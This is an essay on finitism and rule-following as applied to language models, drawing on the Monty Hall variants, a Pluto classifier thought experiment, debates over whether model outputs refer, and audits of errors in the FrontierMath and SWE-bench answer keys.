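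They did test models on a puzzle, the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door and shows a goat. The contestant should then switch, because the car is behind her first door with probability 1/3 and behind the remaining one with probability 2/3. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, so that anybody could see the car, and it still gave the usual answer. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed Fraser's example online or developers had corrected the answer by hand.

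To test this, they needed a variation that nobody had discussed. In April 2025 they asked 20 models about a game that a few survivors play after the apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching. None of their answers took into account that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. Someone who wants a goat should stay, because her first box has a 2/3 chance of containing one and the other box has only a 1/3 chance.

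Collins and Thorne also asked people the question, after explaining the original puzzle and its solution. They set aside four of the 14 replies, two for giving no reasons and two for disputing the original solution. The other ten all mentioned that the goat might now be worth more, although several got the probabilities wrong.

The contrast is striking, but it rests on ten people and one question. The explanation beforehand may also have suggested to them that the new detail was there for a reason. The one-word "yes" that Collins and Thorne set aside matched the models' recommendation. The models' answer isn't exactly wrong either, since the question doesn't specify what the contestant wants. But it leaves out something that most people would find relevant, which is the kind of failure that Collins's theory predicts.

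Collins and Thorne's explanation is harder to test than their prediction. They expect later models to pass once people have discussed their paper, and say that this would reflect a change in what humans have written, not better reasoning. A later success on this puzzle therefore could not count against their explanation; only success on a series of new puzzles, kept unpublished until the test, could. They report one result that already fits their account badly. In one version of the puzzle, Collins kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly. They say that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

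### The premise that Collins adds

Finitism is a view about what a correct answer depends on, and it leaves open what someone must have been through to give that answer. Collins adds the premise that only socialisation gives anyone the ability to go on as the others do. He wrote in 1998 that whoever has social fluency "can follow rules in the Wittgensteinian sense", which makes fluency sufficient for following rules. To argue that an unsocialised machine will fail, he also needs fluency to be necessary.

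Finitism does not imply this. Bloor lists instinct, biology and sense experience, as well as training, among the things that move people to one answer. Two strangers might apply a word to the same new cases because they have similar eyes. Finitism also allows that a system could match a community's next judgement after learning only from the community's written records. Whether that happens is a question of fact, which one could study by comparing the system's answers with those the community goes on to accept.

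Some of Collins's own work weakens the premise. He has long argued that people can learn to talk like members of a group without doing what its members do. He tested this on himself and, though he does not do physics, twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist when answering questions. He takes this to show how much one can learn from language alone. He and Thorne also insist that the language must be mostly spoken, in small groups with a controlled membership, but their evidence for this comes from new research, where little is yet in writing. That evidence is no reason to expect failure with "swan" or "+2", which people have written about for centuries.

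Collins does not think the obstacle is permanent. He suggests that a machine might acquire a moral sense if people raised it in a family, as researchers once tried to raise chimpanzees with human language. He thinks computers are more promising pupils than apes. He and Thorne also imagine a model that joins a group of physicists and learns from their conversation. It would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but they say Collins lacked one too.

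## What follows for a trained model: impossibility or acceptance

Collins predicts that models without a human upbringing will sometimes give answers that people would reject. Finitism seems to support two opposite conclusions equally well, even about a model whose answers always matched ours. If people create the difference between right and wrong by correcting one another, perhaps nothing outside their community can get anything right. But if an answer is right because a community accepts it, the community can also accept a machine's answer.

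The argument for impossibility runs as follows:

1. Examples of a concept's use do not fix its next correct application.
2. Only a practice in which people correct one another makes an application correct or incorrect.
3. A trained model has a record of that practice and no part in it.
4. So a trained model cannot extend a concept correctly.

The argument from acceptance starts from much the same view of correctness:

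1. An application is correct when a community sustains it in its later use, teaching and correction.
2. Nothing in that condition says who or what must have produced the application.
3. A community can sustain an application that a trained model produced.
4. So a model's output can be a correct extension of a concept.

### Learners who have only examples

Johnny left the zoo having seen a few birds, heard some words and been corrected by his father. If finite examples do not fix a model's next application of a word, they do not fix Johnny's either. Kripke's sceptical argument was originally about people. If open-ended examples made correct extension impossible, nobody would ever have extended a concept correctly, and there would be no practice to exclude a model from.

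*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) argues that natural languages do not rest on strict rules of grammar, although many tests of language models assume they do and mark a model down for breaking one. On this account, speakers produce and understand new sentences using flexible patterns that depend on context. Someone who has never heard "cough" with an object still understands "he coughed the candle out". This does not establish finitism, because it is a claim about how people produce language, not about what makes a sentence correct. But it removes one supposed contrast between human learners and models, which is that people have rules as well as examples.

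Correction provides a better contrast between speakers and models. Barman and colleagues point out that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model is tested only against a benchmark, a fixed record of people's judgements about a fixed set of cases. Johnny's father could object to each new mistake, but a benchmark contains only the objections that people have already made.

That is true of the test, but less true of the training. *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) describes how developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text, then adjust it with examples of good answers and people's feedback on its responses. In the later stage, people correct the model and their corrections change what it does next, so "no part in it" is too strong. This continues until the model's parameters stop changing. A small child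 is also corrected long before she corrects anybody else, and nobody concludes that none of her words is right.

### The premise that the impossibility argument leaves out

Even if a model has no part in the practice, it doesn't follow that its answers cannot be correct. The argument identifies the source of the standard and places the model outside the practice, but it doesn't establish whether an outsider can meet that standard. The tourist on the Underground escalator, for example, met a standard without knowing the rule.

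The argument that an outsider must fail to apply a term correctly needs a further premise, that correctness depends on who applies the term. Some applications work this way. A registrar can marry two people by saying words that would have no such effect if a guest said them. A pitch counts as a strike when the umpire calls it one, even if the spectators disagree.

Most classification is different. Suppose the museum's curator receives two typed labels for the same bird, one from an assistant and one from an image classifier. Both read "goose", and she does not know which is which. She compares the bird with her specimens, and any reason to keep one label is also a reason to keep the other. If she then learns which label came from the classifier, she may check the bird again, because she trusts her assistant's eye. But she has no reason to call "goose" correct on one label and wrong on the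 other.

A defender of the impossibility argument can answer that *extending a concept* takes more than producing a correct label. If the curator drew labels from a hat, she would sometimes pin "goose" on a goose. The label would be correct, but nobody would say that the hat had extended a concept. This is a fair point about the phrase, but it shifts the argument to whether the model follows a rule, and the premises about correctness no longer support the claim of impossibility. Collins's socialisation premise would not support it either, since it predicts which answers an outsider will give and does not explain what makes them right.

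A realist, who thinks that the nature of a thing settles what it is correct to call it, rejects an earlier step in the argument, the claim that only mutual correction makes the use of a word correct. On this view, if the ring is brass, then "brass" is the right output whether it comes from a jeweller or a machine.

The acceptance argument establishes only that a model's output *can* be correct, which is also true of a label drawn from a hat. People care about classifiers because they expect them to be right regularly, on cases that nobody has labelled. An argument about the nature of correctness can't establish whether a particular classifier meets that expectation.

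### Three questions about one output

The two arguments seem to conflict partly because people ask three things about a model at once:

- Is its output correct?
- Is it following the rule?
- Does it have standing to set a precedent, so that others should treat its answer as an accepted case?

Even among people, a person can do one of these without the others: act correctly, follow a rule, or have the standing to settle how it applies. The tourist stands on the correct side without following the rule. The tired woman who wrote 352 after 348 was following "+2" but got a step wrong. Johnny can follow the use of "goose" but has no standing to settle what to call an odd bird, since his father or the curator can overrule him. The curator keeps her standing even when she pins a label on the wrong specimen.

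Kusch's versions of the communitarian thesis all concern who can follow a rule. The strictest version says that a rule-follower must currently belong to a group that shares the rule, but even this does not imply that an outsider's output is incorrect. The acceptance argument concerns only the output. One can therefore hold that a model's answer is correct, that the model was not following a rule when it gave the answer, and that nobody has to treat the answer as a precedent.

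### Pluto before and after the vote

Astronomers discovered Pluto in 1930 and counted it as the ninth planet. From the 1990s they found many other icy bodies in the same region, and in 2005 they announced one, later named Eris, that seemed to be larger than Pluto. It was hard to say why Pluto should be a planet if Eris was not. On 24 August 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union voted in Prague to define a planet in the Solar System as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto does not meet the last condition, and the union reclassified it as a dwarf planet.

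Suppose an engineer trained a classifier in July of that year on the mass, diameter and orbit of several hundred bodies, with the labels that textbooks then used. She left Pluto out so that she could test the classifier on it. When she entered Pluto's figures, the classifier returned "planet", and her colleagues marked the answer right. In September she entered the same figures again. She had not changed the parameters, so the classifier again returned "planet", but this time her colleagues marked the answer wrong.

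The model and its input determine the output, and neither has changed. If the verdict has changed, it must depend on something else. So inspecting the parameters, however thoroughly, could not show whether "planet" was the correct answer. A finitist and a realist can agree on this, though they disagree about what else the verdict depends on.

For the finitist, the classifier was right in July because astronomers, teachers and textbook writers still called Pluto a planet and had used it as an exemplar for decades. After the vote they revised the exemplar, and the same output became incorrect. Anyone who now says that Pluto was never a planet is stating part of the new classification.

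A realist can say that planets form a real kind to which Pluto never belonged, so the classifier and everyone else were wrong in July. Or he can say that astronomers replaced one concept with another, each with a fixed extension.

| | "Planet" in July 2006 | "Planet" in September 2006 | What the astronomers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finitist** | Correct | Incorrect | They settled how to go on with the word. |
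| **Realist, one kind throughout** | Incorrect, though nobody knew | Incorrect | They corrected an old mistake. |
| **Realist, two concepts** | Correct for the old concept | Correct for the old concept, incorrect for the new one | They gave the word a new meaning. |

The view that everyone had been mistaken about Pluto is difficult to reconcile with the history. Earlier in the same month, a committee had proposed a definition that would have kept Pluto as a planet and added Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon. Astronomers rejected that proposal, but not because they had learned anything new about Pluto in the following week. The realist can still point out that, before anybody voted, the eight remaining planets already far outweighed everything else near their orbits, while Pluto did not. The astronomers decided only that this difference should matter.

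The two-concept reading is harder to refute here, as it was with "polyhedron", because a formal vote on a definition looks very much like the adoption of a new meaning. The finitist can reply that the definition also has to be applied. Jupiter shares its orbit with thousands of asteroids, yet astronomers still say that it has cleared its neighbourhood. They had to decide that these asteroids do not count against Jupiter, because the meaning of "cleared" did not settle the question.

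A vote also isn't enough for collective acceptance. The new classification lasted because teachers taught it, publishers changed their books and people corrected those who still counted nine planets. Some planetary scientists never accepted the definition and still call Pluto a planet. The classifier's answer is still correct as they use the word, so an engineer who reports that it is wrong has to say whose usage she is following.

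### Before anybody has looked

Suppose the engineer had also entered the figures for Eris in July, and the classifier had returned "planet". Some newspapers had called Eris the tenth planet, but astronomers had not agreed. On the acceptance view, there seems to be no answer to whether the output was correct. The difficulty looks general, because nobody has yet accepted or rejected an output when it first appears, and nobody ever will for most outputs of a widely used system.

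People's remarks also come before any response to them, and most are never corrected or endorsed. The acceptance view would fail if it required a separate verdict on each remark, but it can appeal to usage the community already sustains. Astronomers call Mars a planet, teach that it is one, and would object to anyone who denied it. So when a model outputs "planet" for Mars, the output is correct as soon as it appears, even if the engineer isn't there to judge it.

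This reply requires the finitist to concede that established use can settle whether an output is right before anyone has considered it, at least where anyone with the usual training would agree. He needed a similar concession to explain how a whole village could get a sum wrong. If he refuses it here, he must say that a calculator showing 633 with nobody there to read it is not yet right.

In July 2006 there was no established use to appeal to for Eris, so the finitist's best option is to say that the output was neither correct nor incorrect. If he said instead that the August vote made it incorrect in July, its correctness in July would have depended on whether the astronomers in Prague had time to vote.

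### Borrowed words

An output can be correct only if it means something, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model's outputs do. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) defends the view that a model may borrow the meanings of its words from the people who wrote its training text. The paper begins with a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is the false sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" (Gödel proved it). When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same letters in the sand, the pattern would not refer to anybody.

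Luke knows hardly more about Peano than the ants do. The difference, according to Mandelkern and Linzen, is that he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They extend Putnam's point about "elm" to names. If a model trained on the same sentence also belongs to that community, its word refers to Peano too, even though it has never met anyone. They say that the model uses language and interacts in ordinary ways, and that the usual reasons for excluding it are weak, but they do not claim to have shown that it belongs.

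*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that borrowing a meaning requires an intention. Kripke had said that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as the person he heard it from did. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he is no longer talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider a woman who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window and says that it is a bat, meaning the animal. Her friends suppose she means the equipment. She has still said something false, so her intention, not her friends' interpretation, gives the word its meaning.

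They argue that a language model has no such intentions, even implicit ones, because it is trained only to predict pieces of text. They add that it encodes the letters of "bat" the same way for the animal and the equipment. This second point is weaker, because the fixed code is only the starting point. Later layers change it according to the surrounding words, so the model represents "bat" differently near "cave" than near "wicket".

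Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that this reflects only which words occur together. To show that such patterns are not enough, they imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would have the same parameters and produce the same outputs as one trained on ours, so the meanings make no difference to what the model does.

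An externalist can accept this. If a word's history fixes its reference, two models with identical parameters can produce words that refer to different things, as Putnam's speakers on Earth and Twin Earth did. The thought experiment also does not apply to the planet classifier. The classifier was trained on labels paired with measurements, so a community that used "planet" for moons would have produced different training data and therefore different parameters.

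People can judge whether an output is correct without settling this dispute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from a model's outputs, and say that readers give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by treating them as though a competent speaker had written them. The acceptance view requires little more than this. If astronomers keep the label "planet" beside a body in their catalogue, they have made it an application of their own word, whatever produced the label. Whether the model itself applied a word is a separate question, and its lack of intention may matter there.

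A finitist has a different complaint about deference. The history of a name may be enough to connect "Pluto" with Pluto, but the history of "planet" consists of past applications, and no one in July could have worked out from these what astronomers would call Pluto in September. A speaker who defers to botanists about elms repeats their past use, but she will also change her answer if a botanist corrects her tomorrow. The astronomers' new use of "planet" in September doesn't change the classifier's answers until the engineer retrains it. So if speakers can borrow a community's meanings because they belong to it, a finitist will want to know whether the model is open to correction.

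### Wrong output, no mistake

When a classroom chart of nine planets went out of date, nobody said the chart had made a mistake. But if a teacher had returned from a long expedition that September and told her class there were nine planets, her colleagues would have told her about the vote and expected her to take account of it.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that people can judge a language model's output wrong, but that the model has not made a commitment whose failure would count as *its* mistake. He relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. In a conversation with a model, only the person does the challenging. An output has standing in the conversation only if someone reads it. That person decides whether it is correct, and the people who use or deploy it answer for the consequences.

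This is a case against saying that models follow rules, but it does not support the impossibility argument, because an output can meet a standard if people can hold it to one.

Janović and Babič use a different argument and reach a more hesitant verdict. They distinguish a system that knows a rule and applies it, one that follows a rule without knowing that it does, and one that merely behaves as if it followed a rule, as the Earth "obeys" gravity. Human speakers mostly follow the rules of language without knowing them, and Janović and Babič ask whether models do too. They adopt the philosopher Paul Horwich's theory, which explains a word's meaning by an idealised law that describes when people accept sentences containing it. They think training may build something like this law into a model. But Horwich also considered whether a rule-follower must be able to correct herself. Janović and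 Babič say that a model revises an answer only when somebody prompts it to, and they conclude that this weakens the case for calling it a rule-follower.

The factual claim is too sweeping, because models that write out their working before answering sometimes go back and change a step. Self-correction is also the wrong test for a communitarian. Baker and Hacker's Crusoe corrected himself, but communitarians still wanted someone else who could hold him to his pattern.

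A user can correct a chatbot, at least within one conversation. For example, she says a date is wrong, and the chatbot apologises and gives another. To find out whether it is responding to the standard or only to her displeasure, she would also have to object to a correct date. A pupil who changed his answer every time the teacher frowned would not be following the rule "+2", even if he usually ended with the right number.

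Fenoglio thinks that no test of this sort could settle the matter. In his view, taking on a commitment is "positional", meaning that it depends on having a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and no increase in a model's abilities could give it that place. This resembles Bloor's view that being a rule-follower is a status people confer.

But a status of this kind can change when people's conduct changes. Improving a piece of metal won't turn it into money, but people can start using it as money at any time. If a model's exclusion is positional, it is a fact about how people currently treat models. Fenoglio says he leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems a position. This is hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere that the asymmetry between people and models is a "philosophical necessity".

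People currently treat models as participants only in part. They tell a chatbot that it got something wrong, a kind of remark Bloor calls a gloss. But users direct their claims to the company, so the mutual claims in Gilbert's analysis are missing. For Bloor, a rule-follower must also see herself as taking part, and there is no agreed way to find out whether a model sees itself that way.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) discusses a further case, in which artificial agents interact and develop shared signals while working on a task, without first learning a language. The paper concludes that whether they follow a rule or merely accord with one depends on one's philosophical commitments, and that the structural facts are the same either way. A communitarian would need more of those facts to decide. If the agents have merely converged on the same signals, they have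 only common habits, like Bloor's six people before they compared their lists. If they also object to wrong signals and change their own when others object, they meet more of Bloor's conditions. Fenoglio says that conventions among models become norms only when *people* take them up, but Bloor's account of institutions gives no reason to require people.

### If people accept whatever the model outputs

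The classifier had no vote in Prague, but its labels might still become precedents if observatories copied them into catalogues and astronomers compared new bodies with those already listed. This would not show that the classifier had standing. Similarly, when two captains toss a coin to decide who kicks off, the coin has no authority over them. The result binds them because they agreed to the toss, and they could have agreed on something else.

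In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) study how this might happen with language on a large scale. They cite an estimate that people used language models on at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. In their account, a model's wording affects a community's language only if people adopt it and keep using it, and institutions have the most influence because they put wording into templates and style guides. They stress that a common phrase becomes a norm only under further conditions, for example when people start treating departures from it as errors.

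They also explain why widespread agreement with a model may be worth little. Suppose 100 museums each have a specimen of Johnny's odd bird, and their curators, working separately, would label 60 of the specimens "goose" and 40 "swan". If the curators all consult the same classifier and accept its output, they may label all 100 "goose". The labels would look like 100 judgements in agreement, but they would all come from the classifier.

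The change can also be slow. Suppose there are many such labels, 40 percent of them say "swan", and each year museums replace a random 5 percent of all the labels with ones that say "goose". After *n* years, 40 × 0.95ⁿ percent of the labels say "swan". That share is 38 percent after one year, about 24 percent after ten, and about 14 percent after twenty.

This suggests an objection to the acceptance view. If enough people rely on a model, they may come to accept whatever it outputs, and then it will be right about everything simply because it is popular.

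People can rely on a label without accepting it in the relevant sense, which is part of the answer. After twenty years most labels read "goose", but "swan" is a mistake only if people correct those who write it. Even if they do, "goose" can conflict with other things they accept. If they classify birds by how they breed, and this one breeds only with swans, they have grounds for rejecting "goose", even though nobody has used those grounds yet. The village's total was open to criticism in the same way.

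The objection is strongest if people give up those other grounds and agree that a goose is whatever the classifier labels "goose". Then no output could conflict with anything they accept. In a comparable case, in section 50 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that one can say neither that the standard metre, the metal bar in Paris by which people measured other things, is one metre long nor that it is not. If people treated the classifier as the standard for "goose", its labels would likewise no longer be right or wrong. So the acceptance view implies that outputs can be correct only while people have some way of rejecting them, and a model's popularity does not make it right about everything.

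People might lose that way without ever agreeing to. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe a feedback loop in which familiar wording comes to seem appropriate, so the standards people use to judge a model's outputs drift towards those outputs. Unlike the vote in Prague, this drift has no date, no text and no opponents who can say what they are opposing. If the museums want it to remain possible for the classifier's labels to be wrong, they need to keep some curators who can identify a goose without the classifier.

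## Evidence from labels, answer keys and tests of rule extension

A museum can measure how often its classifier misidentifies geese if it keeps curators who can recognise them. Researchers test language models similarly, by comparing outputs with answers that people already trust. Such a test shows how reliably a model matches people's practice, but it is doubtful whether it can also show what makes that practice correct. In 2026, many of the trusted answers turned out to be wrong, and finitists and realists describe those corrections differently.

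### A rule in the prompt

Barman and colleagues asked whether a model that gets sums right is following the rule for adding. They wrote the rule into the prompt so the model did not have to infer it. Under this rule, the model takes the last digit of each number, adds them and any carry, writes the last digit of the sum in front of the answer so far, and removes the two digits it has used. For 95 + 17, it adds 5 and 7, writes 2 and carries 1. It then adds 9, 1 and the carried 1, writes 1 in front of the 2, and carries 1 again. With no digits left, it writes the last carry in front to get 112. Longer numbers need more steps, but the steps are no harder.

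They tested five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 100 pairs of numbers at each of seven lengths. Qwen3-32B gave the right sum for 90 percent of the five-digit pairs and 39 percent of the 35-digit pairs. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 percent to zero over the same range, and the smaller models were below 5 percent by 25 digits. The supplied rule still helped Qwen3-32B at 35 digits. Without it, the model got 26 percent right when asked for the sum alone and 14 percent when asked to work step by step in its own way.

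Part of this decline is what we would expect from slips accumulating over more columns. If a clerk gets five columns right 90 percent of the time, and her slips are independent, she will get 35 columns right 0.9⁷ of the time, or about 48 percent. Qwen3-32B's 39 percent is not far below that. The same calculation gives Llama 25 percent, so its fall to zero must have another cause.

The models also had to write down every step. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps. It correctly answered 96460 for 55900 + 40560, but its steps had 0 for every digit of the answer, and the last step gave 100000. So it did not get the sum from the steps it wrote down, though it may have added the numbers another way. The figure of 24 is a little uncertain, because an appendix to the paper mentions that even a more lenient scoring found no correct execution. On either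 count, most of the right answers did not come from the rule as supplied.

Another of their tests separates finding a rule from applying it. They took 214 school word problems, such as one about a woman who collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, which is (a − b − c)d in this example, and then use it on a new problem with the same structure. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 problems. It then answered 181 of the new problems correctly when the quantities were ordinary, but only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits.

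This model's errors are more like those of a clerk who knows the formula but makes a slip in a long multiplication than like those of Wittgenstein's pupil, who would consistently write 1004 after 1000. To find a model like the pupil, one would have to look for wrong answers that consistently fit some other rule, and a falling percentage of correct answers doesn't show whether there are any.

### What the addition test leaves open

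Scoring these tests assumes that a 35-digit sum has one right answer, the one given by ordinary addition. Kripke's sceptic would question that assumption whatever the score. Even if a model scores zero, she can suggest that it has always meant some other function by "plus" and has calculated it perfectly, and that we call its answers errors because we are adding. The test measures a model's reliability against a standard that the testers and their readers share, and the scores would be the same whether past use, the nature of number or the agreement of mathematicians fixed that standard.

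Barman and colleagues accept this for successes but are less careful about failures. They write that the problem of plus and quus predicts the collapse on longer numbers. It does not, because the problem arises just as much for people and models that add perfectly.

Their training experiments are more relevant to finitism. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums with up to 20 digits, then tested it on longer ones. In one version they gave it only the text of the sums. In another they added information about the size and digits of the numbers, and in a third they marked which column each digit belonged to, without telling the model how to carry.

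| What the model got besides the sums | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Information about size and digits | 99% | 73% | 10% |
| Marks for the columns | 92% | 73% | 34% |

All three versions learned from sums of the same lengths, but they continued differently beyond 20 digits. As with the curves through three points, something besides the examples determined how each version continued. Still, nobody proposed that the right answer at 24 digits was different for the third version than for the first.

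The results also do not set a limit for the strongest systems of 2026, because the models tested were open-weight and had at most 70 billion parameters. The researchers switched off the mode in which the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering, capped the length of the output, and gave the models no tools. A model that can run code does not need to carry digits in text, and the researchers say that tools might extend the rule further.

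### An answer key with errors

Barman and colleagues could compute the exact answers to their sums. For harder questions, experts have to write the answer key, and they can be wrong. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of original problems that usually take a specialist several hours. A model submits a short program that returns its answer and scores a point if the answer is correct.

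Expert mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem before Epoch used it. Epoch AI reports that second reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20 problems in a random sample, a rate it compared with that of ImageNet, an older collection of labelled images. Epoch then repeated the review with the help of AI. In May 2026 it announced, in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that the new review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, that it believed most of the flags were correct, and that people would check them all. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, a total of 147 out of 350.

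Suppose the writer of one of these problems overlooks a case and enters 11 in the key, and a colleague checks the entry and agrees. A model that answers 12 in April scores nothing. In June a reviewer finds the missing case, and the same answer earns a point. The realist says the key was always wrong and the model was right in April, while a finitist can say the mathematicians have re-decided the question.

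The finitist's description fits Pluto better than this case, because nobody changed what the problem asked. He does better to treat 11 as he treated the village's total, as conflicting with methods the author herself accepted.

One could test whether a correction fixed an oversight or made a new decision. Several mathematicians who had seen neither key would solve the problem independently and then read one another's work, and the problem's author would be shown the case she left out. If they all arrive at 12 and she agrees at once, it was an oversight. If they disagree, and still disagree after reading each other's arguments, the question had no settled answer and the new key records a choice. Epoch's counts of corrected problems do not separate the two kinds.

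Such a test would distinguish the two histories without deciding between finitism and realism. A finitist can explain why everyone arrived at 12 by their shared training, and a realist can explain a lasting split by saying that the question was ambiguous. They still disagree about errors that nobody finds, as they did over the village's total, and Epoch left 203 of the remaining 338 problems unchanged. Anyone who thinks that experts' acceptance makes an entry right has to explain why the first estimate of 1 in 20 was too low, when the experts had accepted nearly all the entries that Epoch later changed.

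These corrections also reversed the usual roles of model and examiner, because AI helped identify disputed entries that experts had approved. Epoch changed entries after people had examined the objections. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that the models' ranking stayed broadly the same on the corrected set but their scores rose, so they had previously lost points for answers that their examiners now consider right.

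### Programs that work and fail the test

Programming tests contain a different kind of error. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs that programmers reported and fixed in public software. A model reads the bug report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fixed program passes hidden tests that the original programmers wrote for their own fix. In 2024, three experts independently checked each problem and removed the unfair ones.

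OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described a new audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4 percent. Those 82 are about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems. The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited problems, which were selected because they were hard for o3, but The Decoder reported it as a share of the whole benchmark.

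In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a working repair did not need. For example, one report described a tool for drawing diagrams of programs that ignored certain notes about types. The original programmer fixed this with a new function called get_annotation, and the tests required a function of that name. The report never mentions the name, so a repair that made the tool read the notes correctly would still fail if it called the function something else. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that the description had left out. One original repair fixed three separate faults in a function, but the problem described only one of them.

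The finitist has a stronger case here than with FrontierMath. The original programmers wrote those tests to check whether their function get_annotation worked, and there was nothing wrong with them then. The tests became faulty when other people used them to judge *any* solution to the problem. Those people then had to decide which features of the old repair mattered, a question similar to the one Johnny's father faced about the bird by the pond.

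A realist can answer that whether the tool reads the notes is a fact anyone can establish by running it. On this view, the tests never measured that fact properly, and the 2024 experts overlooked the problem. To find out whether they overlooked it or applied a laxer standard, one could give the same problems to two new groups of engineers, one with the 2024 instructions and one with the 2026 instructions. If both groups reject the test for get_annotation, the 2024 experts missed something. If only the group with the 2026 instructions rejects it, the standard has changed.

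OpenAI's audit also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, so the model matched the programmers' choice of name because it had information about their later work. A correct extension reached this way is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a fault that nobody has repaired yet.

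The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, since a test whose answers have leaked can make a company's rivals look better than they are. Bloor would want to know this, and it may help explain why OpenAI looked for flaws. But the flaws exist whatever the motive, because any programmer can read the test and see that it requires the exact name get_annotation.

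### Engineers who disagree

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports how two groups of reviewers judged the same problems. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 problems in the public set as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers examined each problem. They had to form an opinion from the description, the tests and the original solution before seeing the automated analysis.

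The researcher and the agents counted 200 problems as broken, or 27.4 percent of the set, while the engineers counted 249, or 34.1 percent. The two groups' explanations of the faults overlapped in 74 percent of the cases that the agents had flagged. They differed most over tests that accepted an incomplete repair, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the set and the agents in 4.1 percent. Engineers were also more likely to find several faults in one problem. An independent programmer audited the whole set in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* and estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the problems were unsolvable.

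Everyone here agrees that many of the problems are bad, but not on how bad a problem must be to count as "broken" or on which fault to blame. The figures compare one method of review with another, so they do not measure how often the five engineers disagreed with each other. The engineers also saw the machine's analysis before they had finished.

A majority label can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of competent engineers would call a certain problem broken. A randomly chosen panel of five will have a majority for "broken" about 68 percent of the time, so two such panels will contradict each other on about 43 percent of problems like this one. A developer who trains or grades a model on one panel's verdicts will therefore mark some of its answers wrong that another panel would have marked right.

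A realist will probably treat this disagreement as noise and ask more engineers. With 500 of them, the majority would almost always choose "broken", but she would learn only what most engineers think. The finitist can fairly ask why "broken" should already have an extension that includes this problem if 40 percent still disagree after hearing every argument. With FrontierMath there was usually a calculation to check, but no calculation can determine how much a programmer may reasonably leave unsaid. Engineers learn that from the reports and repairs they have worked with. Here it is more honest to train the model on the split than on the majority answer.

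### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can leave part of the judging to a computer. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician writes out definitions, a theorem and every step of its proof, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so people don't have to agree on each step. If the program accepts the proof, anyone who still doubts the theorem has to doubt the starting assumptions or the program.

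But the program checks only the statement it receives. Suppose someone writes Euler's formula in Lean and defines "polyhedron" so that only convex solids qualify. Lean will accept a correct proof, and the hollow cube is not a counterexample because it is not convex. Lean does not determine whether this is the theorem that mathematicians had been arguing about since 1758, because that depends on how they use "polyhedron". The dispute over VIPER concerned a similar gap between the description of a chip and the chip itself.

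In September 2026 OpenAI published a machine-written solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, along with a proof written for the proof checker Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean version contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. So a reader who trusted the paper because of the Lean check would have been relying on a check of a different proof.

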